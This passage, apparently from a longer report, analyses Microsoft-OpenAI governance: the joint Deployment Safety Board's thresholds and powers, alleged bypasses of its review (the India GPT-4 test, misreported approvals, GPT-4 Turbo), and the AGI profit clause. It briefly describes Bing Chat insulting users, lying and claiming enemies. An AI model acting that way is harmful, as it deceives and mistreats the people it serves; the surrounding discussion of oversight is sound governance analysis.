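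Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith called Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, "so mercurial" and too risky, but Summers joined the board anyway. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, joined in March 2024. GeekWire described Microsoft's role as "closer to a shadow veto", which overstates its influence in Summers's case. But Altman asked Microsoft's executives "can you guys live with it?" before accepting the final list. He was not a neutral go-between, because the new directors would supervise him and oversee the investigation into his dismissal.

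Nadella gave a different account at the trial. According to GeekWire, he testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the conversations about directors, and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him as saying that a director should have contacted Microsoft beforehand because it was OpenAI's largest investor and partner. He said he made the job offers to keep the team together and away from competitors. In his deposition, he called hiring them "definitely not my preferred thing".

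This account is plausible about Microsoft's motives. Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" and diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams to support it, so a collapse would have badly hurt Microsoft. The account is less convincing when it treats Microsoft as a bystander. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023) reported that on 20 November, before the new board was settled, Nadella was already telling interviewers that "surprises are bad" and signalling a bigger role in OpenAI's governance.

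Musk's lawyer also asked Nadella about a podcast interview in which he had said of OpenAI, "we are below them, above them and around them". Nadella answered that he meant the technology, and that if OpenAI imploded, Microsoft would still have its position in the AI that the two companies were developing. That answer helps explain why the board could do so little to resist, since staff who moved to Microsoft could have continued much the same work.

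When asked why none of his suggested directors had a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". But he also testified that he never received a specific explanation for Altman's dismissal beyond the board's public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid". He therefore had little basis for ruling safety out. The board is partly to blame for this, because it gave its most important partner no reason to support the decision.

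### The approval rights in the 2025 restructuring

Microsoft's formal rights became important again when OpenAI set out to replace the capped-profit company. The 2019 voting rules may no longer have applied by then, because OpenAI Global, LLC had replaced OpenAI LP as the vehicle for investors in 2023. But the approval rights had survived in some form. Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, testified that they covered the conversion into a public benefit corporation. He also stressed that Microsoft had no board seat and "zero voting rights". Microsoft therefore could not vote on the board's decision to convert, but it could refuse its consent afterwards. This gave it leverage in the negotiations over the AGI clause.

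The conversion also changed who could obstruct a future merger. Delaware law generally requires the holders of a majority of the voting stock to approve a merger, so Microsoft could not block one alone with its stake of roughly 27 percent, unless a separate contract gives it more power. The Foundation gained some protection through a special class of shares, Class N. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) sets out terms that protect those shares from changes, including changes made through a merger, that would hurt their holder disproportionately. The MOU also requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. That duty applies to directors, so Microsoft can still vote its own shares for commercial reasons.

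## The joint Deployment Safety Board and how it was meant to work

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board for testing models for danger before release, and set up its processes in 2021. Neither the AGI clause nor Microsoft's approval rights required such testing. The main public account of the board's design is a short passage in a document that Microsoft (2023) prepared for the British government before that November's AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced AI. Microsoft wrote that it had foreseen the need for a thorough review before release, "focused on AI safety and alignment", where alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend.

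Microsoft had an interest in making the board look good. Governments were deciding how to regulate AI, and the company stressed that it had acted before any law or outside commitment required such reviews. But Microsoft had little reason to invent a board whose existence OpenAI could have denied, and trial testimony from 2026 also refers to a deployment safety board. The passage is therefore good evidence that the board existed and reviewed models, but weak evidence of how strict it was.

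### When a model had to go before the board

The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and any model that crossed one needed the board's review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft did not say what the thresholds were or which abilities they covered. They might have been scores on tests of dangerous skills such as hacking, or just a comparison with the last model the board had cleared.

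Thresholds of this kind are hard to apply because developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do. The board's review itself included "model capability discovery", so somebody had to test a model, or guess at its abilities, to decide whether it needed the review that would examine those abilities properly. A low threshold would mostly avoid this problem by sending nearly every new model to the board, but a high one would leave a lot to the judgment of whoever ran the first tests, most likely OpenAI, which trained the models.

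Murati's testimony suggests that OpenAI made some of these decisions itself. She testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). That claim would have been believable only if OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly decide this without Microsoft. AI Directory reported that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer at the time, and made sure the model went through the board anyway. Peters describes the board as OpenAI's and Futurism's *Under Oath* describes it as internal, but it was probably the joint body, since the names match.

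"Downstream deployment" presumably meant using a model in someone else's product, such as one of Microsoft's. This second trigger mattered for GPT-4, the only model Microsoft named among the "several" the board had reviewed. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot in its search engine. OpenAI announced GPT-4 five weeks later, and Microsoft then confirmed that Bing Chat had been using it. The public had therefore first used GPT-4 through Microsoft, so a review tied only to OpenAI's own release could have come too late.

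On paper, the board also addressed a common worry about the partnership. The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* raised the possibility that OpenAI had to share its models with Microsoft, in which case OpenAI's own caution would hardly matter because Microsoft could deploy an unsafe system by itself. The post was later updated with a note about the joint board. If the board had to clear Microsoft's deployments, OpenAI's reviewers had some say over what Microsoft did with models short of AGI, which the AGI clause did not cover.

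The reviews came late in a model's development. Microsoft mentioned no joint review before training, or before OpenAI's own staff began using a model, so a system that stayed inside OpenAI might never have reached the board. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) now lists separate safeguards for each stage, starting with containment during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and finally protections for outside release.

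### What the reviewers saw

For each review, the companies' teams prepared records of how they had dealt with a model's risks, which Microsoft called "detailed artefacts". The teams drew on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rulebook for AI products, and on OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models. The records covered mapping, measuring and managing risks, three tasks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets out in its guidance on AI risk.

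Microsoft used Bing Chat to illustrate the three tasks. To map the risks, it worked with OpenAI on red teaming the model, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses. A team of experts then attacked the application itself over many rounds, while other testers looked for problems that could arise in ordinary use. To measure the risks, Microsoft built partly automated tests for harmful content, unsupported claims and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions. To manage them, it released Bing Chat in stages, added filters and links to sources, and limited the number of exchanges in a session.

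Microsoft did not say how much of this work went to the joint board. Some of it was probably part of a later review, which Microsoft ran alone, of the model as built into a product. During that review, Microsoft could stop its own product without OpenAI's agreement. The joint board would have made the most difference where one company would otherwise have decided alone, either because OpenAI was releasing a model itself or because Microsoft was satisfied with a product that worried OpenAI.

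The board seems to have relied on evidence from the organisations that wanted to release the model. Microsoft wrote that the records included outside evaluations "as appropriate", so a review could presumably go ahead without any. Microsoft did not say whether board members could demand more tests or send in their own testers. Without that power, a board that spots a gap in the evidence has to trust the developer to fill it, which is a serious weakness when the developer is in a hurry to launch.

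### Who decided and what they could order

The board's membership is unknown. In the same document, Microsoft named Brad Smith and Kevin Scott as co-chairs of its own Responsible AI Council, but it did not name the joint board's members or say how many seats it had. It is also unknown whether the two companies had equal votes, whether the members were executives or safety specialists, and how the board settled ties.

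If each company had three votes and the two sides disagreed about a model, the outcome would have depended on the rule for ties. If a release needed a majority, a tie would have stopped it, in effect giving each company a veto. If blocking a release needed a majority, a tie would have let it go ahead, and either company could have released a model that the other thought unsafe. If the companies' chief executives settled ties, the board would have been little more than an adviser in the hardest cases.

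The board's powers are almost as unclear. Microsoft described a "review" but did not say whether the board could delay a release, order changes or forbid it. Some evidence suggests it could at least withhold approval. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If this is right, the board ruled on individual features as well as whole models and did not approve everything automatically. The other two enhancements may have failed review or still been waiting for it. Microsoft also reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, so the process could be bypassed.

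OpenAI has been more open about the powers of its own Safety and Security Committee, which it announced in May 2024, than about those of the joint board. In September 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the committee would gain the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches until safety concerns were addressed. Until then it could only make recommendations. Altman also gave up his seat on it. Outsiders can now ask whether the committee has ever delayed a launch, and criticise it if it failed to do so when it should have. The joint board is much harder to hold to account because nobody outside the companies knows what powers it was meant to have.

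Even a board with strong powers would have had a problem with incentives, because both companies expected to make money from a release. Each had good reason to stop a model that might embarrass it or drive away customers, and Microsoft, with many large corporate clients, may well have been more cautious about that. But neither would suffer most of the harm if a model helped someone carry out a serious attack on the public, so a joint board is worse at catching dangers to the public than dangers to one of its members.

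### Contract term or agreed practice

The board probably rested on an agreed practice, though a contract may have required it. Microsoft cited no contract and described a "process" that the companies were still refining and expected to "evolve over time", which sounds more like a working arrangement than a fixed obligation. The 2019 agreement predates the board by about two years, so any binding term would more likely be in a later deal. The most obvious candidates are the investments of March 2021, the year the board began, and January 2023. The companies publish only summaries of their contracts, so the lack of any public mention is weak evidence that no such term exists.

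Murati's testimony does not settle the question. If people at OpenAI thought the legal department could exempt a model, there may have been written rules to interpret. But companies also ask lawyers to interpret internal policies, and news coverage of her testimony focused on whether Altman had told the truth, with little on where the board's authority came from.

The consequences of ignoring the board would depend on whether its review was a contractual duty or only a practice. If it was only a practice and OpenAI released a model without review, Microsoft could complain to OpenAI's directors or refuse to sell the model, but it would probably have no case in court. American judges use the way two companies have worked together to interpret an unclear contract, but they are much less willing to infer an entirely new duty from it.

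If a contract term required the review, Microsoft could sue over a skipped one, but it would have trouble proving damages because it would have no measurable loss until the model caused harm. A court order halting the release would be more useful than damages, but only if it came quickly.

A better term would have tied the review to something each company wanted. For example, Microsoft's licence could have covered only models the board had approved. Microsoft would then have had no right to use an unapproved model in its products, much as it had no right to AGI under the AGI clause. OpenAI would have required a different penalty, since it owned the models and needed no licence. Microsoft mentioned no penalty for either company, so the consequences of ignoring the board are unknown.

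### Whether the board still operates

It is unclear whether the board still operates. Microsoft described it in the present tense in October 2023, but OpenAI has since built up its own release oversight. In an update on its voluntary commitments, published before the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) described the Safety Advisory Group, which draws staff from across the company to assess risks and advise its leaders, and the Safety and Security Committee.

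The committee was still active in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined both it and the nonprofit board. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes the committee's role in overseeing OpenAI's risk management as important and challenging. OpenAI could run its own reviews and still take part in one with Microsoft, so none of this shows that the joint board has ended.

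The joint board would cover less than it once did. While Azure was the only outside cloud offering OpenAI's models through an API, reviewers from the two companies could oversee most of the ways a model reached the public. Microsoft's licence stopped being exclusive in April 2026, and a board of only Microsoft and OpenAI representatives has no obvious authority over other distributors. The board could still be useful before a model's first release, because a flaw that OpenAI fixed then would not reach any distributor's customers.

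If the companies have closed the board, they had no evident duty to announce it. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The joint board does poorly by that standard, because outsiders cannot check its thresholds or decisions and do not know whether it still meets.

### The failed testing agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has also considered a contract under which a competitor would test its models. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already spent part of that summer testing each other's publicly available models, looking for problems their own tests might have missed, including misalignment and a tendency to make up facts.

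A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly came close to a formal version. The Information first reported this in September 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the main terms. Earlier that year, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement under which each would test the other's models for flaws or potential dangers. Each would get API access to the other's models that were already on sale, but not to unreleased ones. Both promised not to keep the other's data.

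The evidence that the deal collapsed is weaker than the evidence that the talks took place. Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal reached the contracting stage and was then "abandoned for unknown reasons". But that wording came from coverage on a podcast, The AI Daily Brief, and the headline of the Chinese summary describes the talks as still under way. The word "neared" in The Information's own headline is consistent with a deal that fell through. The deal probably did collapse, but nobody has publicly established why.

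Ehsan guessed at several reasons. One is that a rival that tests a model learns where it is weak and gets material for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. This would be a strong objection to sharing unreleased models, but it is less convincing for the reported terms, which covered only models already on sale and did not let the tester keep any data.

Liability is a more likely reason. If Anthropic warned OpenAI in writing about a dangerous flaw and OpenAI kept selling the model, anyone harmed could use the warning to show that OpenAI had known. A company's lawyers might reasonably prefer not to sign a contract that would regularly produce such warnings. The threat of liability is also much of the safety case for the agreement, because a company that fears being sued over a warning has a reason to act on it.

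Anthropic would have had a better motive to find faults than Microsoft had on the joint board, since a rival gains when OpenAI's product looks unsafe and Microsoft loses sales when a launch is late. But under the reported terms Anthropic would have tested models only after their release, and the summary mentions no power to have a model withdrawn. The joint board reviewed models before release and could apparently withhold approval. Giving a competitor early access and a say over release would combine a rival's motive with the board's ability to act before launch. It would also make the worries about trade secrets much more serious, and antitrust regulators might object to one company delaying another's product.

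OpenAI is still trying to work with its competitors on safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was developing steps with Anthropic and Google DeepMind to address safety issues. But so far OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have completed a round of tests without making a binding commitment to continue testing. Companies may cooperate on safety more readily when either can stop at any time, but the public can then rely on that cooperation much less.

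## Releases reported to have gone ahead without the board's approval

Reporters and witnesses have described three occasions in 2022 and 2023 when Microsoft or OpenAI allegedly bypassed the joint Deployment Safety Board, but only the first was clearly a release without approval. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India. The other two accusations mostly concern what Altman told his colleagues. That winter he reportedly told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three GPT-4 features, when it had approved only one. In 2023 he allegedly misreported a lawyer's opinion on whether a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a review, though that model probably did go through the joint board.

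By late 2023 the rule was fairly clear. In a document for that November's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI wrote that the joint board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". This implies that neither company could release such a model unless the board agreed, whereas Microsoft had described only a review, which could have been advisory. OpenAI also called GPT-4 the first eligible deployment, so the joint board was handling its first case in the winter of 2022. People at both companies may have been less sure of the rule then than OpenAI's later summary suggests, which might excuse a misunderstanding but not hiding it.

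### Microsoft's test of an early GPT-4 in India

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India through Bing without users knowing, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises Farrow and Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker article. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago* reports that Microsoft tested its chatbot in India and Indonesia between November 2022 and January 2023. OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 until March 2023.

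An OpenAI model answering questions in Microsoft's search engine looks like the kind of downstream deployment that the two companies had agreed to review first. That seems true even of a small test, because the users were members of the public. If small tests needed no review, either company could have exposed thousands of people to a new model before the joint board had looked at it. Microsoft could have argued that a small test was not a deployment, since software companies routinely try out features on a fraction of their users.

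On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user complained on a Microsoft support page about "rude" replies from the chatbot, called "Sidney". Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data company Nomic, later shared the post with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who writes about AI. Marcus publicised it in February 2023, when the newly launched Bing Chat was also insulting users. Futurism pointed out that complaints had reached Microsoft's forum more than two months before Bing Chat's launch.

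The complaint shows that a Microsoft chatbot was giving rude replies to the public in November 2022, but a model older than GPT-4 could have written them. In February 2023 Microsoft told The Verge that Sydney (the usual spelling) was an old codename for a chat feature built on earlier models, which it had been testing in India since late 2020.

Semafor criticised Microsoft for not revealing at first that it had tried the chatbot in India, or what it might have learned from users there, and noted that transparency is one of the company's own principles for responsible AI. The missed safety review became public more than a year later, in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had run the India test without the joint board's approval.

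Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company corrected itself and said that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, that the joint board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, and that approval came later.

This correction is the best evidence for any of the alleged lapses, because Microsoft was withdrawing a denial that had served it better. The mistaken denial is also a little worrying, because a year and a half after the test, Microsoft's spokesman was wrong about whose model the company had shown to the public. Either Microsoft's records of such tests were poor or nobody checked them before he answered.

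The later approval is only a partial defence of Microsoft. It suggests that the joint board eventually examined the model and found nothing bad enough to block it, but a late review can't protect people who have already used a model, and reviewers may hesitate to reject one that is already running. Kokotajlo also said that the joint board learned of the tests from reports of Bing's strange behaviour and then did nothing to stop a wider release. If he is right, the joint board also failed to act on what users had found.

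Madhyamam adds that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the India test, but this is doubtful. Business Today (2023) carried an earlier Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 into Bing, but that warning concerned the public launch in February 2023. Madhyamam may have confused the two events. The difference matters because if OpenAI did advise against the India test, it knew about the plan in advance and could have taken it to the joint board itself.

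OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. According to a passage that thezvi quotes from the New Yorker article, an employee pulled the director Tasha McCauley aside as she was leaving a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the missed review "just was kind of completely ignored". The passage calls the model an early version of ChatGPT, probably loosely, since Microsoft identified it as an early GPT-4.

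The employee's use of the word "breach" suggests that some OpenAI staff already thought Microsoft had broken a rule. So people inside OpenAI had the information, but it had not reached the people legally in charge.

It is less clear how much of this was Altman's fault. In *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Keach Hagey's March 2025 article in The Wall Street Journal, thezvi writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. That may be too strong, because Microsoft ran the test on its own search engine and Altman may have heard about it only once it was under way. The better criticism is that he did not tell the directors afterwards. This assumes that he knew about the test by the time he briefed them, but he probably did, since he managed the relationship with Microsoft and his own employees were talking about it.

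*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the India test among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023. McCauley testified at the trial that she had worried he was not forthcoming enough with the directors for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. The nonprofit's part-time directors were supposed to restrain a fast-growing company, which they could do only if its chief executive told them when something had gone wrong.

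### The GPT-4 features that Altman said were approved

In the same winter as the India test, Altman assured the directors that the three controversial GPT-4 enhancements had been approved. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that two of the approvals were missing. Several outlets have repeated this story, but it has one published origin, since *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* and thezvi both take it from Hagey's article.

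Hagey's account supports the claim that the directors were given a false assurance, but it does not show that OpenAI released anything without approval. GPT-4's public launch was still roughly three months away, which left time to get the missing approvals, change the features or drop them. Nobody has produced evidence that either unapproved enhancement reached customers before the joint board cleared it.

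A false assurance can be as damaging as a skipped review. The directors could not test GPT-4 themselves, so they had to rely on the joint board's decisions and on Altman to report them accurately. If Toner had taken his word, she and the other directors would have treated two open safety questions as settled, and management would have had little reason to raise them again.

Altman may have been lying, or he may have made an honest mistake. Someone may have told him approval was coming, or he may have heard that the joint board was content with GPT-4 in general and assumed this covered all three enhancements. It is harder to explain why he was so specific about features he knew were controversial. A careful chief executive would have checked before telling the directors how many enhancements had been approved.

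The joint board's records may also have been poor. In her trial deposition, Toner said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, also quoted her as saying that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety. If the joint board was improvising in 2022, it could have approved a feature without recording the decision. But a committee with rough testing methods can still record its decisions, and someone who claims that it approved a product should be able to show the approval.

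Toner had fallen out with Altman by the time these stories appeared. Altman had reportedly tried to remove her from the board in 2023 by falsely telling another director that McCauley wanted her to go. That gives Toner a reason to remember the GPT-4 episode unfavourably. However, her claim is about documents that both companies presumably still have. If the joint board had approved all three enhancements, OpenAI could have settled the dispute by publishing the approvals.

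Altman's testimony does little to settle the question. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he always told the truth, and he answered, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not." That answer is not about GPT-4, and almost anyone would have to admit the same under oath.

The directors also complained that, in the same months, Altman had not told them in advance about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. As far as anyone can tell, that release broke no approval rule. ChatGPT first ran on an older model, and OpenAI says GPT-4 was the first deployment that the joint board had to approve. The rule depended on how capable a model was, not on how many people would use it, so ChatGPT reached the public without going before the joint board.

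### GPT-4 Turbo and the disputed legal opinion

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the directors dismissed Altman. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey, this was the model that Altman told Murati the legal department had exempted from review. Jason Kwon, the lawyer concerned, denied saying so. News reports of Murati's trial testimony mostly refer to an unnamed new model, but the details match Hagey's account.

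According to AI Directory, Murati testified that she made sure the model went through the joint board anyway. If she is right, OpenAI did not release GPT-4 Turbo without a review, and the system worked because a senior executive refused to accept a convenient answer. thezvi assumes OpenAI skipped the review, calling that decision "not crazy" while condemning the alleged lie. Murati was in a much better position to know, although AI Directory gives only a brief second-hand summary of her testimony.

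Altman could reasonably have argued that no review was due, because the companies had agreed to review a model before its first release and GPT-4 Turbo was a variant of a model the joint board had already cleared. A second full review may be a waste of time if a cheaper version can do nothing new. But GPT-4 Turbo could take in far longer documents than the original, and a review is supposed to look for new abilities of that kind. Whether the agreement required a review was therefore a real legal question, so it mattered whether the lawyer had actually answered it.

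Sutskever's evidence on GPT-4 Turbo was secondhand, which limits what it adds. Before Altman was dismissed, Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about him, with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever agreed that the screenshots in that section had all come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the joint board. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he said he had once thought he knew, but only "through secondhand knowledge", and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

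Sutskever did not withdraw the accusation, and he told OpenAI's lawyer that he had learned no facts that changed his view. But his memo and Murati's testimony should be counted as the account of a single witness. The screenshots would be better evidence than either person's memory if they include Altman's original message about the legal department.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, hinted at a defence when she questioned Sutskever. She asked whether he knew if Kwon had really been disturbed by his discussions with Altman, if the model had in fact gone through the joint board, and if Altman had been in favour of that. Her questions are not evidence that the review happened, but they suggest OpenAI wanted to show that it had and that the memo's author had never checked. That would be a good answer to the claim that OpenAI skipped the review, but not to Murati's accusation, based on her own experience,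 that Altman had misled her.

Murati's position makes her a fairly credible witness, though not a neutral one. She now runs Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that competes with OpenAI, and she testified that Altman had undermined her as technology chief and set executives against one another. But she described her criticism as "completely management related". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reported that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his dismissal, so she is unlikely to have invented the story to get rid of him.

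### How independent the accounts are

Most of the public evidence comes from a small group of people who worked together and later fell out with Altman. Murati gave Sutskever material for his memo, which went to Toner, McCauley and a third director, Adam D'Angelo. Reporters later drew on the same people and documents, and thezvi thinks Murati was probably a key source for Hagey's article as well. The amount of press coverage therefore doesn't reliably show how many people saw what happened. Harrison Dupré (2026), for example, took Murati's statement about the legal department from The Verge's report of her deposition.

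The New Yorker investigation draws on more sources. Farrow and Marantz conducted more than 100 interviews and obtained memos by Sutskever and Amodei, but they write that neither collection of documents contains a smoking gun. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". One example they give is that Altman "dissembles about safety requirements". They add that people might have shrugged at any one of these incidents on its own.

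A series of incidents is good evidence only if the incidents are separate and each account is probably true. Toner and McCauley learned about the GPT-4 features and the India test on their own, a year before Murati's screenshots reached the directors, so those two incidents give some independent support to her claim that Altman was unreliable about safety approvals. But people who have stopped trusting a colleague tend to read his later mistakes as lies, and Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he had been waiting until most of the directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman.

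At the time of his deposition, Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI that had risen in value since he left. He would have lost money if his testimony had badly damaged the company. His interests were mixed, though, because he had also founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence.

The trial did not resolve any of this. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims* that the jury heard two former directors and a former member of OpenAI's safety team on a single day. Fortune (2026) reported Toner's testimony about a "pattern of behavior". Musk's lawyers wanted this evidence because it made Altman look untrustworthy, and they did not need to establish which model had needed which approval.

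An earlier investigation by the law firm WilmerHale might have settled the facts, but OpenAI did not publish a report. After Altman returned, a committee of OpenAI's new directors hired the firm to examine his dismissal, and the firm's lawyers interviewed Sutskever. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had found a breakdown in trust, and that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety. According to thezvi's summary of the New Yorker article, the inquiry focused on narrow questions of possible criminal conduct.

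WilmerHale's reported conclusion is compatible with all the alleged lapses. The directors could have lost trust in Altman because he misinformed them about safety approvals, without believing that GPT-4 was dangerous. thezvi takes roughly this view, and regards the idea that "safety people" tried to destroy OpenAI as a false story spread by Altman's allies. OpenAI has not said publicly which approvals existed on which dates, though this could be checked quickly in the joint board's records.

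### Objections, penalties and harm

OpenAI is not publicly known to have formally objected to the India test, and it had strong reasons not to. When the test began, OpenAI and Microsoft were still negotiating the $10 billion investment of January 2023. A complaint would have meant accusing OpenAI's main source of money and computing of breaking a safety rule during the talks. OpenAI's managers may well have raised the matter privately, but Hilton's recollection that people ignored it suggests that any protest was mild.

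Microsoft had less reason to complain. It sat on the joint board, so it could have seen that two GPT-4 enhancements lacked approval. Altman allegedly misinformed OpenAI's directors about them, but Microsoft may not have heard what he said. If GPT-4 Turbo did go through a review, Microsoft had no lapse to object to in that release.

At the trial, Microsoft's lawyers mainly tried to distance the company from the events. Lopatto noted that whenever one of them questioned a witness, the questions amounted to asking whether Microsoft had been there. This approach worked well for meetings between OpenAI's executives and directors, but it would not have worked for the India test, which Microsoft carried out itself.

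Neither company is known to have been penalized. Of the people who caused the problems with approvals, only Altman faced a serious consequence, and he lost his job for less than a week. The directors fired him partly because he had not told them about Microsoft's test, and Microsoft, which had run the test, then offered him a new job. Toner and McCauley, the two directors who had noticed the problems, lost their seats when he returned.

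The known harm from the India test was small. Some users got rude answers, and nobody has reported an injury or serious misuse resulting from it. The users also took part in an experiment without knowing it, which is common in the software industry but harder to defend for a new kind of AI model still awaiting a safety review.

The more serious consequence was probably a missed warning. When Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, users found that it could insult them, lie, sulk and claim to have identified its enemies. Microsoft had to limit conversations, to five turns according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, and then spent months making longer ones workable again. A proper review before the India test could have required Microsoft to collect complaints from users there and report them to the joint board before the wider launch. This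 might not have helped much, because the "Sidney" complaint was already on Microsoft's website and Microsoft reportedly went ahead in February despite OpenAI's warning.

thezvi makes a more ambitious claim about harm, that the India test plausibly had permanent effects on all future AI systems. The argument is that developers train new models on text from the internet, which now includes a great deal about Sydney's behaviour, so later models may learn to imitate it. The general mechanism is plausible, but the India test is the wrong place to put the blame. Hardly anyone outside India noticed the test at the time. Nearly all the famous transcripts, and the articles about them, came from the public launch in February 2023, and by Microsoft's account the joint board's approval had come by then.

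## The profit threshold and the dispute over who could declare AGI

In January 2023, as part of the deal that brought OpenAI $10 billion, the two companies added a profit test to the AGI clause that defined AGI by how much money OpenAI's systems could make for investors. The terms stayed private until December 2024, when The Information described them from documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. Six months later, the clause was at the centre of a dispute that threatened OpenAI's plan to restructure.

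### The test added in 2023

OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive, according to the summary of The Information's report that Willison quotes. Those investors' returns were capped, and OpenAI's documents put the maximum total at about $100 billion.

Reports differ on what happened to the older definition from OpenAI's Charter. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes a single test, in which a system had to both outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and be able to earn the $100 billion. A June 2025 article in The Decoder, based on later reporting by The Information, describes two separate tests. In this version, the original definition stayed in the contract, and the companies added a second category called "Sufficient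 AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board found that its AI could generate the maximum profits due to investors, even if it had not yet earned them.

The later events fit better with there being two separate tests. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so a compulsory profit test would have protected Microsoft for years. Yet Microsoft pushed hard in 2025 to remove the clause, which makes most sense if the board could still declare AGI under the older definition, without showing that its systems could earn anything.

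Under the older definition, the board decided alone. For Sufficient AGI, the board still made the decision, but Microsoft had to approve the method, which could easily determine the result. Suppose the board expected a system to make $8 billion of profit a year. That comes to $120 billion over 15 years, which passes a $100 billion test, but only $80 billion over ten years, which fails. Microsoft could have kept its exclusive rights by insisting on the ten-year method.

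Accounts also conflict on whether Microsoft would have lost access to AGI at all. One of The Information's sources said in 2024 that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that Musk's lawyer also described the 2023 terms as covering AGI. But Piedmont Exedra, reporting on the same day of testimony, wrote that Microsoft gained rights to technology after AGI only in the 2025 restructuring. Microsoft more likely gained these rights in 2025, because OpenAI still stated on its website in 2023 that Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, and Microsoft would have had much less to dispute in 2025 if it already had them.

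Microsoft had good reason to want a stricter test before investing $10 billion. In April 2022, as the company prepared to invest, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire. IBM had relied on Microsoft for its personal computers' operating system, and Microsoft later became the more powerful company. Relying on OpenAI was even riskier, because OpenAI could cut Microsoft off by declaring AGI.

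### Microsoft's $92 billion target

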